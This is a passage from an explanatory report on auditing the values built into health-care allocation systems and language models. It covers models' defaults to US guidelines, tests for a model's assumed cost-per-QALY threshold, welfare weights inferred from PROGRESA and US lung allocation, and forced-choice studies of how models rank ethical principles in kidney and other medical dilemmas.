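| Sided with the US guideline, English prompt | 90.0% | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| Sided with the US guideline, French prompt | 86.7% | 80.0% | 83.3% |
| Followed a US guideline when told to | 76.7% | 80.0% | 86.7% |
| Followed a non-US guideline when told to | 36.7% | 30.0% | 30.0% |
| Followed a non-US guideline, with web search | 79.5% | 67.5% | 56.4% |
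| Followed a non-US guideline, with its full text | 87.5% | 82.5% | 87.5% |

The 90% in the top row is 27 of 30 cases. The journal version, which OC Academy lists as published in *European Radiology* in May 2026, gives the same result for these three models. For that version, Bazerbachi and colleagues also tested MedGemma, a small biomedical model.

Writing the prompts in French hardly helped, which seems to conflict with Wang and Suresh's results for Chinese. But the French prompts were a weaker test because the guidelines came from five countries, and a question in French is no reason to follow a guideline from a country other than France or the US. American sources may also dominate the medical literature more than they dominate writing about taxes or pensions. Bazerbachi thinks training data are almost certainly the main cause, but the companies keep those data confidential.

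Naming the guideline helped, but the models still gave the wrong advice in most cases, perhaps because they didn't know what the guideline recommended. Each model sided with the non-US guideline in at most 3 of 30 cases when it wasn't named, and in 9 to 11 when it was. Telling a model which country it is working in will not help much if it doesn't know that country's rules.

Providing the full text worked best. The thesis's abstract reports accuracy above 90% for all three models, but that figure combines US and non-US guidelines, and Mistral's combined accuracy was actually 88.8%. On non-US guidelines, the models still got between one in eight and about one in six answers wrong. The web-search and full-text tests used about 40 answers for each figure instead of 30, so comparisons with the earlier rows are approximate. Newer models may know foreign guidelines better than these did.

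Tan, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence*, tested knowledge of guidelines on a much larger scale. Their benchmark, CPGBench, uses 3,418 guidelines from nine countries and regions and two international organisations. They extracted 32,155 recommendations and had a language model write a conversation between a doctor and a patient around each one. Eight models, including the one that had written the conversations, then did three tasks:

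- When they saw the whole conversation, they picked out the recommendation in 71% to 90% of cases, depending on the model.
- They correctly named the guideline it came from in only 4% to 30%.
- When the conversation stopped just before the doctor gave the recommendation, their next reply included it in 22% to 63%.

Most models were better at naming British, American and World Health Organization guidelines than those from other places. GPT-5 named more titles than the DeepSeek and Qwen models for most countries, but not for mainland China, where those models come from. No model named more than 60% of the titles from any country or organisation.

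The main lesson of CPGBench for auditors is that a model can recognise a rule and still not apply it. A model that correctly states NICE's range may therefore use a different one when it approves treatments. A low score on the benchmark doesn't mean that a model followed another country's rules, since it may have given vague advice.

### From guidelines to thresholds

None of these studies measured which cost-per-QALY threshold a model assumes when the prompt doesn't name a country. Wang and Suresh's 60 prompts include one about how public health care is funded, but none about what it should pay for a QALY. Expecting models to have a default threshold because they have default laws and guidelines is an argument by analogy.

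The analogy is reasonable, but it may be wrong about which country's rules a model assumes. The United States has no official threshold, while NICE's old range was in use for more than 20 years and is probably the best known in the world. A model that assumes American rules for unemployment insurance could easily assume British ones for a QALY. It could also use the old World Health Organization rule, which isn't specific to any country.

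The closest case is a November 2025 conference abstract, *Country-Specific Adaptation of Health Economic Models With Generative AI*, by Chhatwal, Samur and colleagues, including researchers from NICE. They used generative AI to adapt an American cost-effectiveness model of Alzheimer's disease to the UK, and describe the AI as "partially successful" at finding British costs and quality-of-life scores. The AI converted some costs using relative price levels and filled gaps in the mortality data with global averages. People had to guide the choice of inputs, but the AI then updated and ran the model without supervision.

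Chhatwal and colleagues list costs, quality-of-life scores and death rates as inputs, but not the threshold. A team could replace all of these inputs and still judge the result by an American standard. At about $1.32 to the pound, the American threshold of $100,000 per QALY is roughly £76,000. A treatment that cost £50,000 per QALY in the adapted model would pass at that threshold, though its cost is far above NICE's current upper limit of £35,000.

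### A test for the default threshold

A buyer can measure the default directly. Suppose a hospital in England plans to use a language model, and some of the people who will use it write in Spanish. The basic question could be: "A treatment costs £32,000 per patient and adds one QALY. Should the health service pay for it? Answer yes or no." The test then goes like this:

1. Write eight versions of the question, covering every combination of English or Spanish, pounds or dollars, and England named or no country named.
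2. Ask each version at six prices: £19,000, £32,000, £36,000, £50,000, £90,000 and £130,000. In the dollar versions, convert the prices at the current exchange rate so that the treatment costs the same in real terms.
3. Repeat each question 30 times, starting a new conversation each time. That makes 1,440 short questions.
4. For each version, find the highest price at which the model says yes more than half the time. The implied threshold lies between that price and the next one up.
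5. In separate conversations, ask for the highest price per QALY that the health service should pay, without demanding a bare number. Record the figure, the country that the answer refers to, and whether the model asked for the country.

These prices separate the figures that a model is most likely to have picked up:

| Highest price accepted | Next price, refused | Threshold that would fit |
|---|---|---|
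| None | £19,000 | An estimate of opportunity cost in England, such as £13,000 |
| £19,000 | £32,000 | NICE's range before April 2026 |
| £32,000 | £36,000 | NICE's present range |
| £36,000 | £50,000 | $50,000, common in older American studies |
| £50,000 | £90,000 | $100,000 |
| £90,000 | £130,000 | $150,000 |

If the question names England, the hospital knows what the answer should be. All four versions should switch from yes to no at about the same real price, near £35,000. A gap between the English and Spanish versions, or between the versions in pounds and dollars, is an error.

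If the question names no country, no figure is correct, but differences between the answers show which clues the model responds to. Pounds suggest Britain in any language, so the test has to pair each language with each currency. If the hospital compared only English questions in pounds with Spanish questions in dollars, it couldn't tell whether the language or the currency had changed the answer. A model that switches its answer at the same number in both currencies, say 50,000, is probably repeating a familiar round number regardless of its value in each currency.

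Some results will be ambiguous. NICE's committees use judgment between £25,000 and £35,000, so a model's refusal of a treatment at £32,000 may reflect caution rather than an old range. The figure the model states in step 5 can help distinguish these explanations. Thirty repetitions will reveal only large differences. When Wong's model recommended the emergency room in 9 of 30 runs, the 95% confidence interval ran from 17% to 48%.

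The yes-or-no format also has a drawback, since it recreates the condition in which Wang and Suresh's models most often assumed one country's rules. The format still suits a hospital whose software requires a yes-or-no answer. If staff will chat with the model instead, the answers to step 5 better indicate what they will see.

### Checking for an out-of-date figure

A model can pick the right country and still use an old figure. NICE changed its cost-effectiveness range in April 2026, so a tester can check for this by asking what range NICE now uses to appraise most new medicines, and since when. An answer of £20,000 to £30,000 is out of date. A model whose training ended before the change won't have the new range unless it searches the web or somebody supplies it, so the tester should ask both with and without web search.

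The next step is to ask the model whether a medicine at £32,000 per QALY falls within NICE's range. That figure is within the new range but was outside the old one. A model that quotes the new range and then places the medicine outside it is not applying it.

The check has to use a rule that has changed. Tan and colleagues noticed that GPT-4o seemed to follow some guidelines published after its release. They read through 20 such cases and found several explanations, including that new guidelines often repeat old advice. The automatic grading was also sometimes too generous. One guideline recommended the drug tebentafusp, but the grader gave credit for a vague mention of immunotherapy. When the rule is a threshold, the grader should accept only the exact range.

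The tester should repeat the check whenever the supplier changes the model or NICE changes its methods, and take the correct answer from NICE's manual each time.

### Remedies for wrong-country answers

Wang and Suresh recommend that a model ask for the location when the answer depends on it. This is a good rule for a public chatbot, although frequent questions annoy people and can burden newcomers who don't know the local terms. The developer of a hospital's software already knows the country and can put it in the model's standing instructions, so the model doesn't need to ask. Wong proposes the same fix for triage, but Wong's results show that language can still affect the advice once the location is specified, and Bazerbachi's show that a model may lack information about the local rules.

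If a clarifying question isn't possible, the answer can start with its assumption, for example "This answer uses NICE's range of £25,000 to £35,000 per QALY." A pharmacist in Dublin would then see that the answer was meant for England. The statement doesn't help if the user doesn't know that thresholds differ, or if the system passes the recommendation straight to other software. It can also be wrong, since a model may name one country's range and apply another's.

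Supplying the official document has the best evidence, because it raised accuracy on non-US guidelines from about a third to more than four-fifths in Bazerbachi's tests. A threshold is a single range, so it may be easier for a model to follow than a scanning guideline, though nobody in these studies tested one. Letting the model search for the document saves someone from having to keep it up to date, but is less reliable. Search helped less than the full text in Bazerbachi's tests, and in Ceron and colleagues' tests it significantly reduced American defaults in only one of the three models.

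The safest way to stop a model from assuming one country's threshold is for the developer to store the figure in a settings file, together with the country, the date and the official source. The model can still extract the cost and the QALYs gained from the medical evidence, but ordinary code calculates the net benefit. For the £32,000 treatment that adds one QALY, the code returns a net benefit of £3,000 at a threshold of £35,000, whatever language the user writes in. If NICE changes its range again, the developer only has to edit one line of the file.

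This works only when the value judgment is a number that a developer can write down. Nobody could replace Wong's triage advice with one setting, so there the model has to rely on the stated location and the local guideline. Even with a fixed threshold, a model that looks up costs and quality-of-life scores can take them from the wrong country. If it used an American price of £60,000 for a treatment that costs the NHS £30,000, the code could wrongly reject the treatment. Each input therefore also needs a recorded country and date.

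## Inferring values from an allocation rule or its past decisions

A points table or a trained classifier can rank people for years without anyone having written down its welfare weights, which set how much a benefit to one person counts against a benefit to another. An analyst can still work back to these weights from the system's decisions. A designer normally starts with welfare weights and looks for the best allocation. In the *inverse problem*, the analyst starts with the allocation and how much each person would gain from the resource, then looks for the weights that would make that allocation the best one. This is a form of *revealed preference analysis*, and it uses the same reasoning that turned a probability cut-off into an implied threshold.

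### From gains at the margin to implied weights

Suppose a home-care agency has a fixed number of places and two groups of applicants, G and H. Within each group, it first takes the people who would gain most. The last person it takes from G gains 2 units of benefit, and the last from H gains 4. If a unit counted the same in both groups, the agency could do better by moving a place from G to H, where the next applicant would gain almost 4. So its allocation is best only if a unit of benefit to G counts about twice as much as a unit to H.

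The general result follows from the same argument. Let *w* be a person's welfare weight and *m* the gain from giving that person slightly more of the resource. Moving a small amount from G to H changes the weighted total in proportion to:

*w*(H) × *m*(H) − *w*(G) × *m*(G)

If this were positive, the move would be an improvement. If it were negative, the opposite move would be. At the best allocation it must therefore be zero, and the same holds for every pair of people who receive some of the resource. Weight times gain then equals one constant, *k*, for all of them:

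implied weight = *k* ÷ *m*

The size of the budget determines *k*, which cancels out when one weight is divided by another. In the example, G's weight divided by H's is 4 ÷ 2, or 2. The method can produce only ratios, since doubling every weight would leave the best allocation unchanged.

The formula uses the gains of the last people served, and an analyst who uses average gains instead can conclude that the wrong group counts for more. Suppose the people the agency serves from G gain 6 units on average and those from H gain 5. From these averages, the analyst would conclude that G counts for slightly less than H, although the agency's decisions at the margin imply that G counts for twice as much.

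### Classifiers as allocations

Hu and Chen (2019), in *Fair Classification and Social Welfare*, apply this result to machine learning. They treat a favourable label, such as an approved loan, as a good that the classifier allocates. They prove that whenever a classifier assigns labels by minimising its errors, there are welfare weights that would lead a social planner with the same budget to choose the same labels. A developer who only wanted accuracy has therefore, in effect, chosen those weights.

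The proof requires the analyst to supply a formula for how much each person gains from the label. The proof works for bad classifiers as well as good ones, so finding weights that fit a classifier is not evidence that anybody believed in those weights.

With a yes-or-no label, the weights are also less definite than the formula suggests. If an applicant who would gain 5 units gets a place and one who would gain 4 does not, that decision is best if the first applicant's weight is at least 0.8 times the second's. The two weights could therefore be equal, or the first could be 100 times the second. Only a pair with one applicant just above the cut-off and the other just below it, or a large number of different pairs, can narrow the range.

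Hu and Chen also found a reason not to infer values from the presence of a fairness constraint. Many developers limit the gap between two groups on some measure, such as the error rate, and tighten the limit to make the classifier fairer. They prove that for support vector machines, a common kind of classifier, a tighter limit can leave both groups worse off. In a hypothetical case, a classifier that approves 60% of qualified applicants in one group and 50% in the other could halve the gap by approving 52% and 47%. This can't happen when the number of places is fixed, because places that one group loses go to the other. Where the number can vary, an auditor should check who receives the benefit before concluding that the constraint protects anyone.

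### Who benefited from PROGRESA, and who came first

PROGRESA, an anti-poverty programme that the Mexican government started in 1997, paid poor households an average of 197 pesos a month, then about $20, if they regularly took their children to the doctor or sent them to school. Within poor villages, officials ranked households by a poverty score based on income, housing, occupation, language and other characteristics. Indigenous households ranked well above otherwise similar ones. In *What Do Policies Value?*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) examined whether this was because the policy valued them more or because they had more to gain.

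Björkegren and colleagues first estimated how much households gained from the grant. The government had phased the programme in at random across the 506 villages in its evaluation, with 320 joining in the summer of 1998 and 186 in 2000, so comparing the two groups shows the grant's effect. They applied a regression that let the effect differ with a household's characteristics to 6,784 eligible households. On average, the grant raised consumption by about 16% and slightly reduced young children's sick days, but had little effect on school attendance. Some households gained far more than others, and consumption rose by an especially large amount in indigenous households.

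The second step was to find the values that would best explain the ranking, given those gains. The model is:

value of serving a household = *w* × (*a* + Σ *b* × effect on each outcome)

Here *w* is the household's welfare weight, which can vary with income, household size, indigenous status, and the age and education of the head of the household. Each *b* is the weight on one outcome (consumption, health or schooling), and *a* is the value of giving the grant, regardless of its effects. The model also includes random error, so the ranking doesn't have to follow the formula exactly.

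For any choice of weights, the model gives the probability that the top household would come first out of all 7,767, that the second household would come first out of the rest, and so on down the list. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of the whole ranking. A computer then searches for the weights that make the real ranking most probable. Statisticians call this model a *rank-ordered logit*.

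The search would fail if *w* could vary with everything that affects a household's gain, because the computer could then set every *b* to zero and explain the ranking with *w* alone. The method therefore needs an *exclusion restriction*, which means that some characteristics must affect how much a household benefits but not how much its benefit counts. Björkegren and colleagues used details of household composition, such as the number of women aged 20 to 34. If two households match on everything in *w* but differ in these details, any consistent difference in their ranks must come from the effects of the grant.

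The table compares the priority that each characteristic brought with the welfare weight that the method inferred from it:

| Characteristic | Priority in the ranking | Implied welfare weight |
|---|---|---|
| Indigenous | 0.606 | −0.174 |
| Income (log) | −0.237 | −0.190 |
| Each extra household member | 0.116 | 0.104 |
| Each extra year of the head's age | −0.020 | −0.016 |
| Head finished middle school | −1.007 | −0.727 |

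Both columns are in logs, so zero means no difference. The two figures are similar for most characteristics, with the exception of indigenous status. Being indigenous raised a household's priority considerably, but the implied weight of −0.174 means that a benefit to an indigenous household counted only about 0.84 times as much as the same benefit to a similar non-indigenous one.

Suppose a household's priority score is its welfare weight times its gain, and one household's score is twice another's. If both would gain the same, the first household has twice the weight. If the first would gain twice as much, the weights are equal, and if it would gain three times as much, its weight is two-thirds of the other's. Someone who knows only the order in which households were served can't tell which of these is true. VoxDev's *The hidden values in government policy decisions* (2026), a summary by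 the researchers, also points out that a policy ranking two groups equally may strongly favour one of them if that group benefits much less.

The PROGRESA result depends on how the analyst measures consumption. The main estimate uses logs, which count a given percentage rise as equally good for everyone. An extra 20 pesos is then worth nearly twice as much to a person living on 100 pesos a month as to one living on 200. When Björkegren and colleagues counted pesos equally instead, the implied weight on indigenous households became positive, though still small next to the other weights. This choice partly determines whether concern for poor people appears in the benefit or in the weight. It seems safe to conclude that larger gains explain much of the priority that indigenous households received, but the evidence that the policy put them at a disadvantage is much weaker.

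The weights on outcomes have to be interpreted relative to the families' own preferences, because families chose how to spend the grant. A family that has balanced food against savings gets about the same value from the last peso put toward either. If the policy valued both as the family does, it would make no difference which one the grant increased, and *b* would be zero. The estimate for consumption was well above zero (6.07, with a 95% interval from 4.04 to 7.19), which suggests that the policy valued consumption more than the families did. One possible reason, according to VoxDev, is that the designers feared parents were spending too little on their children.

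The estimates also allow comparisons with other values. A poverty score introduced in 2003 implied a slightly positive weight on indigenous households (0.062). In a survey of 429 Mexican residents twenty years later, the median answers implied a weight of 0.065. The 1999 ranking therefore differed from both in how it weighted indigenous households, a difference that was not visible from the priority figures alone.

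### How distance came to be 81% of a lung score

The best-known revealed preference analysis of organ allocation found values that nobody had deliberately chosen. Before the US transplant network moved to a points system, it ranked lung candidates by category. Candidates were grouped by distance from the donor's hospital, and everyone within 250 nautical miles came before everyone farther away, except that children had separate rules. Age group and blood type divided the candidates further, making 36 categories in all. The *lung allocation score*, which combined medical need and expected survival on a scale from 0 to 100, decided the order only within a category.

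Stewart, Wood and colleagues (2021), in *A revealed preference analysis to develop composite scores approximating lung allocation policy*, approximated these rules with a simple formula. They took the rankings for 5,913 adult donors in 2018, about 2.6 million ranked entries, and fitted a rank-ordered logit. The resulting score was:

score = 0.040 × lung allocation score − 0.007 × distance − 1.601 if under 12 ± 1.008 for blood type

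The last term is positive if the candidate's blood type is identical to the donor's and negative otherwise. One can read the formula as an exchange rate between distance and lung allocation score. A candidate gains one point by being 143 nautical miles closer or by having a score 25 higher.

To compare the importance of the four factors, Stewart and colleagues calculated how many points separated the best and worst values of each. Distances in the data ran from 0 to 4,415 nautical miles, so distance could change the score by 30.9 points, out of 38.4 for all four factors together. That is the source of the 81%. The same calculation with a shorter maximum distance gives quite different shares:

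| Factor | Farthest candidate at 4,415 miles | At 1,000 miles | At 500 miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 81% | 48% | 32% |
| Lung allocation score | 10% | 27% | 35% |
| Blood type | 5% | 14% | 18% |
| Age | 4% | 11% | 15% |

Alcorn (2020) published the 81% figure in *Continuous Distribution of Lungs Summer 2020 Prioritization Exercise*, with a footnote saying that 4,415 miles might be an infeasible distance and that proximity's share was far lower at shorter distances. Alcorn added that proximity still outweighed the other factors, but under the fitted formula this is true only if the farthest candidate is more than about 550 miles away. In the 2022 conference slides *The Continuous Distribution Model*, Farr gave 81% as proximity's share of the score without mentioning the distances behind it.

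The policymakers had drawn circles, and nobody had chosen 81% or even 0.007 points per mile. Crossing a boundary mattered more than any difference in medical need, while distance within a circle made no difference, and the formula averages the two effects. Stewart and colleagues warn that the values they inferred may not be the ones that policymakers intended. Even so, putting a number on distance was useful. UNOS's *Building a new, more flexible system for organ allocation*, an interview with staff of the organisation that ran the network, reports that many people knew geography mattered but were shocked by how much proximity counted, which nobody had measured until then.

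The averaging can reverse individual decisions. Suppose two adults have the donor's blood type. One is 200 miles away with a lung allocation score of 50, and the other is 251 miles away with a score of 90. The old rules put the first ahead because the second was one mile outside the 250-mile circle. The fitted formula gives them 1.6 and 2.9 points, which puts the second ahead. The formula ordered about 90% of pairs the same way as the real rankings, but it tends to err near the boundaries, where the old policy was most controversial.

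Unlike the work of Björkegren and colleagues, this analysis also doesn't distinguish between the gain and the welfare weight. It measures only how much each factor raised a candidate's priority, like the first column of the PROGRESA table. Lungs deteriorate on a long journey, so a nearby patient may get priority because the transplant is more likely to work. A high score for proximity therefore doesn't prove that the network cared more about patients who lived near donors.

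### When the inferred weights are wrong

Any error in the estimated gains causes an error in the weights. If the last person whom the home-care agency takes from G gains 3 units instead of 2, G's implied weight relative to H drops from 2 to 1.33. A weight may be unreliable if it changes when the analyst estimates the gains by another reasonable method. Björkegren and colleagues repeated their work with causal forests, a machine-learning technique that can find more complicated patterns than their regression, and got similar results. But when they left consumption out of the outcomes, the weights returned to roughly the raw priorities.

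Correct estimates can mislead as well, since people decide based on what they believe at the time. If the agency's managers thought that the last person in each group would gain 3 units, they meant to treat the groups equally. An auditor needs the managers' forecasts to infer what they valued, and the actual gains to work out how the policy in effect weighs the groups.

A constraint that the analyst doesn't know about will also look like a preference. Suppose each place for someone in H costs the agency twice as much as a place for someone in G. A pound then buys the same benefit at the margin in both groups, and the implied weights are equal. With unequal costs, the formula becomes:

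implied weight = *k* × cost ÷ gain

In PROGRESA this hardly mattered, because almost all the households in the sample qualified for nearly the same payment. Legal and biological limits can have the same effect as costs. They often show up as a sharp jump in the ranking, where people on one side of a line always come first, however much those on the other side would gain. The 250-mile circle is an example, and plotting rank against distance would have revealed the jump.

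Mistakes are harder to detect. An analyst who inferred values from the decisions of the American care-management algorithm described earlier would have found a lower welfare weight on Black patients, although the cause was a bad proxy. Random mistakes measurably worsen the model's fit, but systematic mistakes fit as well as real values do, and no amount of data on the decisions can distinguish the two. An analyst can instead show the implied weights to the people responsible and see whether they defend the weights or change the rule.

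Sometimes very different weights explain the decisions equally well. If nearly all the indigenous households in a sample were also poor, an analyst could not tell from the data which characteristic had brought them priority. The estimates would then have wide intervals and change sharply when the analyst added or removed one characteristic. The problem is harder to notice when it involves something that officials could see but the data don't record. Björkegren and colleagues give the example of a policy that favours needy households regardless of how they spend the money. If the neediest also increase their food consumption most, an analyst using the method may wrongly conclude that the policy places value on food consumption. This is a real possibility for PROGRESA, since officials designed its score to identify poor households and included no estimates of how the grant would affect them.

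Finally, the data have to contain the right comparisons. If every household had gained the same amount from PROGRESA, the ranking would have shown which households came first but not which outcomes mattered. If a rule puts every child ahead of every adult, the decisions set a minimum for the weight on children but no maximum, and the software may return an enormous weight or fail to converge. A weight near zero can be just as misleading. If all the lung candidates in a sample had lived within 250 miles of the donor, distance would have seemed irrelevant.

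Before using the real decisions, an analyst can check for several of these problems by choosing a set of weights, generating artificial decisions from them with realistic errors, and testing whether the method recovers the weights. If it doesn't, its results for the real system deserve little trust.

### What to report with the estimate

A weight of 0.84 on indigenous households would be easy to misuse if an auditor published it alone. A fuller entry for the 1999 PROGRESA ranking might look like this:

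| Item | Finding for indigenous households |
|---|---|
| Priority before allowing for benefit | 0.606 higher, in logs |
| Implied welfare weight | 0.84 (95% interval 0.80 to 0.96) |
| Choice that changes the answer | Above 1 if every peso counts equally |
| Main assumption | Details of household composition affect the gain but not the weight |
| People covered | Households in poor villages with both a young child and a school-age child |
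| Priority if all welfare weights were equal | 1.987 higher, in logs |
| Effect of equal weights on outcomes | Average consumption about 1.6% higher, with sickness and missed school almost unchanged |

The interval has to allow for uncertainty in both steps. Björkegren and colleagues reweighted the households at random many times and repeated the whole procedure, including the estimates of benefit, each time. An auditor who treats those estimates as exact will report an interval that is too narrow. When the system makes only yes-or-no decisions, a range of weights may fit equally well, with no single best estimate.

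The last two rows help people without an intuition for welfare weights. They show that a programme with equal weights would have ranked indigenous households much higher than the real one did, and how that would have affected consumption, health and schooling. VoxDev suggests that a local organisation could run a similar audit on a proposed vaccine allocation and take the results to a public hearing, with or without the policymakers' permission. People there could argue about the change in who gets vaccinated without understanding a rank-ordered logit.

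An auditor should also list the cases that the fitted weights get wrong, especially if those cases cluster near a boundary, and give the range of the data behind any percentage. "25 points of medical priority count as much as 143 miles" is harder to misread than "distance is 81% of the score", because it doesn't depend on the farthest candidate in the data. The evidence supports saying that PROGRESA's ranking was consistent with a lower weight on indigenous households under stated assumptions. Concluding that Mexican officials cared less about those households would require evidence of what the officials knew and intended, such as minutes, forecasts or interviews.

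## Testing which allocation principles a language model follows

An auditor can invent as many cases as they want for a language model to decide, and so can choose which comparisons to test, whereas an analyst studying the Mexican officials' single ranking of households is limited to the comparisons it contains. In a *forced-choice test*, each case offers two defensible options that serve different values, and the model has to pick one. The auditor then looks for the priorities that best explain the model's choices.

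### How to build a forced-choice test

Suppose a hospital wants to know how much a model favours young patients. It writes a case in which one liver could go to a 60-year-old, who would gain 10 years of life, or to a 30-year-old. It changes only the number of years that the 30-year-old would gain, and asks each version 20 times, in a new conversation each time. These results are made up:

| Years gained by the 30-year-old | Runs that chose the 30-year-old |
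|---|---|
| 10 | 20 of 20 |
| 8 | 19 of 20 |
| 6 | 10 of 20 |
| 4 | 1 of 20 |

The model is evenly split at 6 years, so it counts a year for the 30-year-old about 1.7 times as much as a year for the 60-year-old (10 ÷ 6). If it had gone from 20 out of 20 at 8 years to none at 6, the weight would lie between 1.25 and 1.7. The hospital would then need to test a version at 7 years to narrow the range, because repeating the old versions would not help. The hospital should also swap the order of the patients in half the runs, in case the model favours whoever comes first.

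Many values don't come in years. Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, label each option by its effect on four principles from medical ethics: autonomy (the patient's wishes), beneficence (the patient's good), nonmaleficence (avoiding harm) and justice (a fair balance between the patient and everyone else). An option scores +1 on a principle that it promotes, −1 on one that it violates and 0 otherwise. The model of the choice is:

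log-odds of choosing option 1 = Σ *w* × (score of option 1 − score of option 2)

The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of choosing option 1 to the chance of choosing option 2. The sum runs over the four principles, and each *w* is the weight the decision-maker gives to one of them. If option 1 promotes only autonomy and option 2 promotes only beneficence, the log-odds are the weight on autonomy minus the weight on beneficence. This difference is about 1 for a decision-maker who chooses option 1 in 73% of such cases. Software finds the four weights that best fit all the cases, then converts them into shares that add up to 100%.

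The shares exaggerate how strongly a model's choices favor one principle over another. Under the conversion that Chandak and colleagues use, a 40% share for one principle and a 10% share for another means the model sides with the first in only about 59% of head-to-head cases between the two.

Asking a model what it values is much easier than testing its choices, but Chandak and colleagues cite several studies in which models acted against their stated values, and one in which doctors did the same. In their own data, the models' explanations covered most of the principles on both sides of a dilemma (86% on average), yet the models picked the same option nearly every time. A reader of one explanation would learn which principles the model can name, but not which one it usually follows. General statements are also vague, since a stated belief in fairness could mean support for a coin toss or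 for giving priority to the sickest patient. Stated values are still worth recording as claims to check against the model's choices.

### Two patients and one kidney

*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on pairs of kidney patients that other researchers had already shown to people. One experiment used 14 pairs that differed in at least one of age, drinks per day before diagnosis, and number of dependents. Nine of the pairs differed in only one of these. Each model judged every pair 60 times. Like most people, the models favoured younger patients and lighter drinkers, but they disagreed about dependents. Claude 3.5 Haiku preferred the patient with fewer dependents, while GPT-4o and two DeepSeek models preferred the patient with more, as people did. When age or drinking differed as well, however, the choices of GPT-4o and the DeepSeek models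 no longer matched people's.

Agreement on single features also didn't carry over to trade-offs. In another experiment, 289 people and the models compared eight kinds of patient, defined by age (young or old), drinking (rare or frequent) and whether they had had skin cancer. People usually put age before drinking, but they sometimes chose the older patient if the younger one drank heavily and had had cancer. Both DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, while Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 always chose the lighter drinker. Within the range tested, these models never traded their top priority against the other features, so it worked like one of the liver scheme's hard constraints.

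When people could toss a coin instead of choosing which patient should get a kidney, they did so across most of the pairs of patients. The models almost never did. Dickerson and colleagues reworded the option, for example as "Both patients deserve the kidney", but this made little difference. Extra training on 3,960 human decisions helped only partly. With the coin available, a small model, Qwen 3 14B, predicted 66% of people's answers after the training, up from 45%. But more than 60% of the retrained models' coin tosses were in cases where people had chosen a patient, and the models missed more than 75% of the tosses that people made.

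Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026), in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, found almost the opposite. In their cases, two patients need the same kidney and are identical except that patient B used to smoke, drink heavily or abuse drugs. B has stopped, and the doctor expects B to do as well as A after the transplant. The study tested 12 models, seven of them both with and without extended reasoning, for a total of 19 set-ups. In an earlier survey that used the same cases, 67.6% of people gave the kidney to A and most of the rest decided randomly. The models decided randomly in 82.6% of their answers.

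The models do hold B responsible. In a related set of cases, they rated B's responsibility for the harmful behaviour at 4.43 out of 5, compared with 4.42 for people. Hosseini and colleagues conclude that models judge much as people do but refuse to act on the judgment. This conclusion is slightly oversimplified, because in the cases where the models had to allocate the kidney, they blamed B less than people did on every question. Much of that difference came from versions in which B could not have known the risk. In those versions, the models rated B's responsibility for the kidney failure at 2.1 out of 7, while people's ratings barely changed.

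In the versions where B knew the risk, which allow the cleanest comparison, the models rated B's responsibility for the kidney failure at 5.1, about the same as people's average of 5.2, but gave A the kidney only about a quarter of the time. Across all the versions, the models also rated deciding by past behaviour as more unfair than people did (5.6 out of 7, against 3.9). This may explain why they held B responsible but usually did not give A the kidney.

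Models favoured lighter drinkers in the earlier study but ignored drinking in the later one. Hosseini and colleagues suggest that models choose readily when patients differ in something like age or health, but randomise when patients differ only in blame. The earlier study did not specify that heavy drinkers would do just as well after the transplant, so the models may have used drinking to predict survival rather than to assign blame. That would reconcile the two results, though only Llama 3.3 appears in both studies and newer training could explain part of the change. Auditors need to state the prognosis in every case, because otherwise the answers mix a prediction with a value judgment and nobody can separate them afterwards.

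### How little a model's decisions vary

The 50 dilemmas in the study by Chandak and colleagues cover a wider range of medicine. In one, a doctor must decide whether to hold a patient against their will in a psychiatric emergency. Holding the patient serves beneficence and nonmaleficence at the expense of autonomy and justice. A language model drafted the cases. Physicians reviewed 110 of them, rejected 60 and edited about half of those they kept. Twelve models then answered each case ten times in the role of an experienced physician advising a patient, and 25 American physicians answered each case once.

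A typical case split the physicians 18 to 7. The typical model gave the same answer at least nine times out of ten in 82% of cases. The average correlation between disagreement among physicians and variation in a model's own answers was almost exactly zero, so models were, on average, no less consistent on the cases that divided the physicians most.

This compares one decision-maker with 25, and a single physician who answered the same case ten times might be just as consistent. The difference matters when many patients rely on the same model. If 1,000 patients brought the typical case to physicians who thought like this panel, about 720 would get one recommendation and 280 the other. If they all asked one model, nearly all would get the same recommendation. This consistency is partly a virtue in allocation, because similar patients get similar treatment. But a bias in the model would affect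 every patient in the same way, and asking it again would not provide a second opinion.

Ten identical answers to a case give an auditor little more information than one, so the 50 cases provide not much more than 50 observations for estimating the weights.

As a group, the physicians gave autonomy a 43.7% share. Eight of the 12 models fell within the range around the group's overall profile that contained 95% of the individual physicians. The other four (GPT 5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Perplexity Sonar Pro) gave autonomy between 6.1% and 12.8%. OpenAI paid for part of the study, so it is mildly reassuring that one of its models is among the outliers.

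A model's distance from the physicians is a more reliable result than its ranking of the principles. When eight physicians relabelled the cases without seeing the original labels, mostly the same models came out closest to the panel and furthest from it. But only six of the 12 models kept the same top principle, and only two kept the same full ranking. Buyers should therefore give little weight to a claim that a model "puts beneficence first".

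### What the models count as justice

The pattern was much more uniform in *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (Zhao, Han and colleagues, 2026), where all 11 models chose justice more often than any other principle. Each model answered 208 cases about patients with rare diseases, giving a single letter for each. When one of the options stood for justice, the models chose it between 57% (Qwen3 14B) and 70% (DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-OSS-20B) of the time.

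Zhao and colleagues divide justice into four kinds: priority for the greatest need, help for people who face barriers to care, equal distribution, and the greatest overall benefit. When the models chose justice, they chose equal distribution most often and priority for need much less often. The researchers conclude that models favour equal shares even when some patients are sicker.

That conclusion depends on an odd definition of equality, which concerns whether a therapy that costs, say, $2m a year is justifiable when it uses a disproportionate share of a limited budget. A model that refuses such a drug therefore counts as choosing equality. But the refusal is equally consistent with a concern for opportunity cost, since at $100,000 per QALY the same $2m would buy 20 QALYs for other patients. To tell the two principles apart, an auditor needs cases in which they lead to different decisions,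 such as a single dose of a drug that would give one patient ten more years and another patient two. Someone who wants equal chances would toss a coin, while someone who wants the greatest benefit would give the dose to the first patient.

The choice of cases may also explain why these models all had similar profiles, while those tested by Chandak and colleagues had quite different ones. In about 60% of the rare-disease cases, a committee makes the decision, often with a budget or a limited number of places at stake. A benchmark full of such cases will show what models have in common in how they treat budgets, but it is less informative about how they would advise a patient who wants to refuse surgery.

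### Who decides, and who writes the instructions

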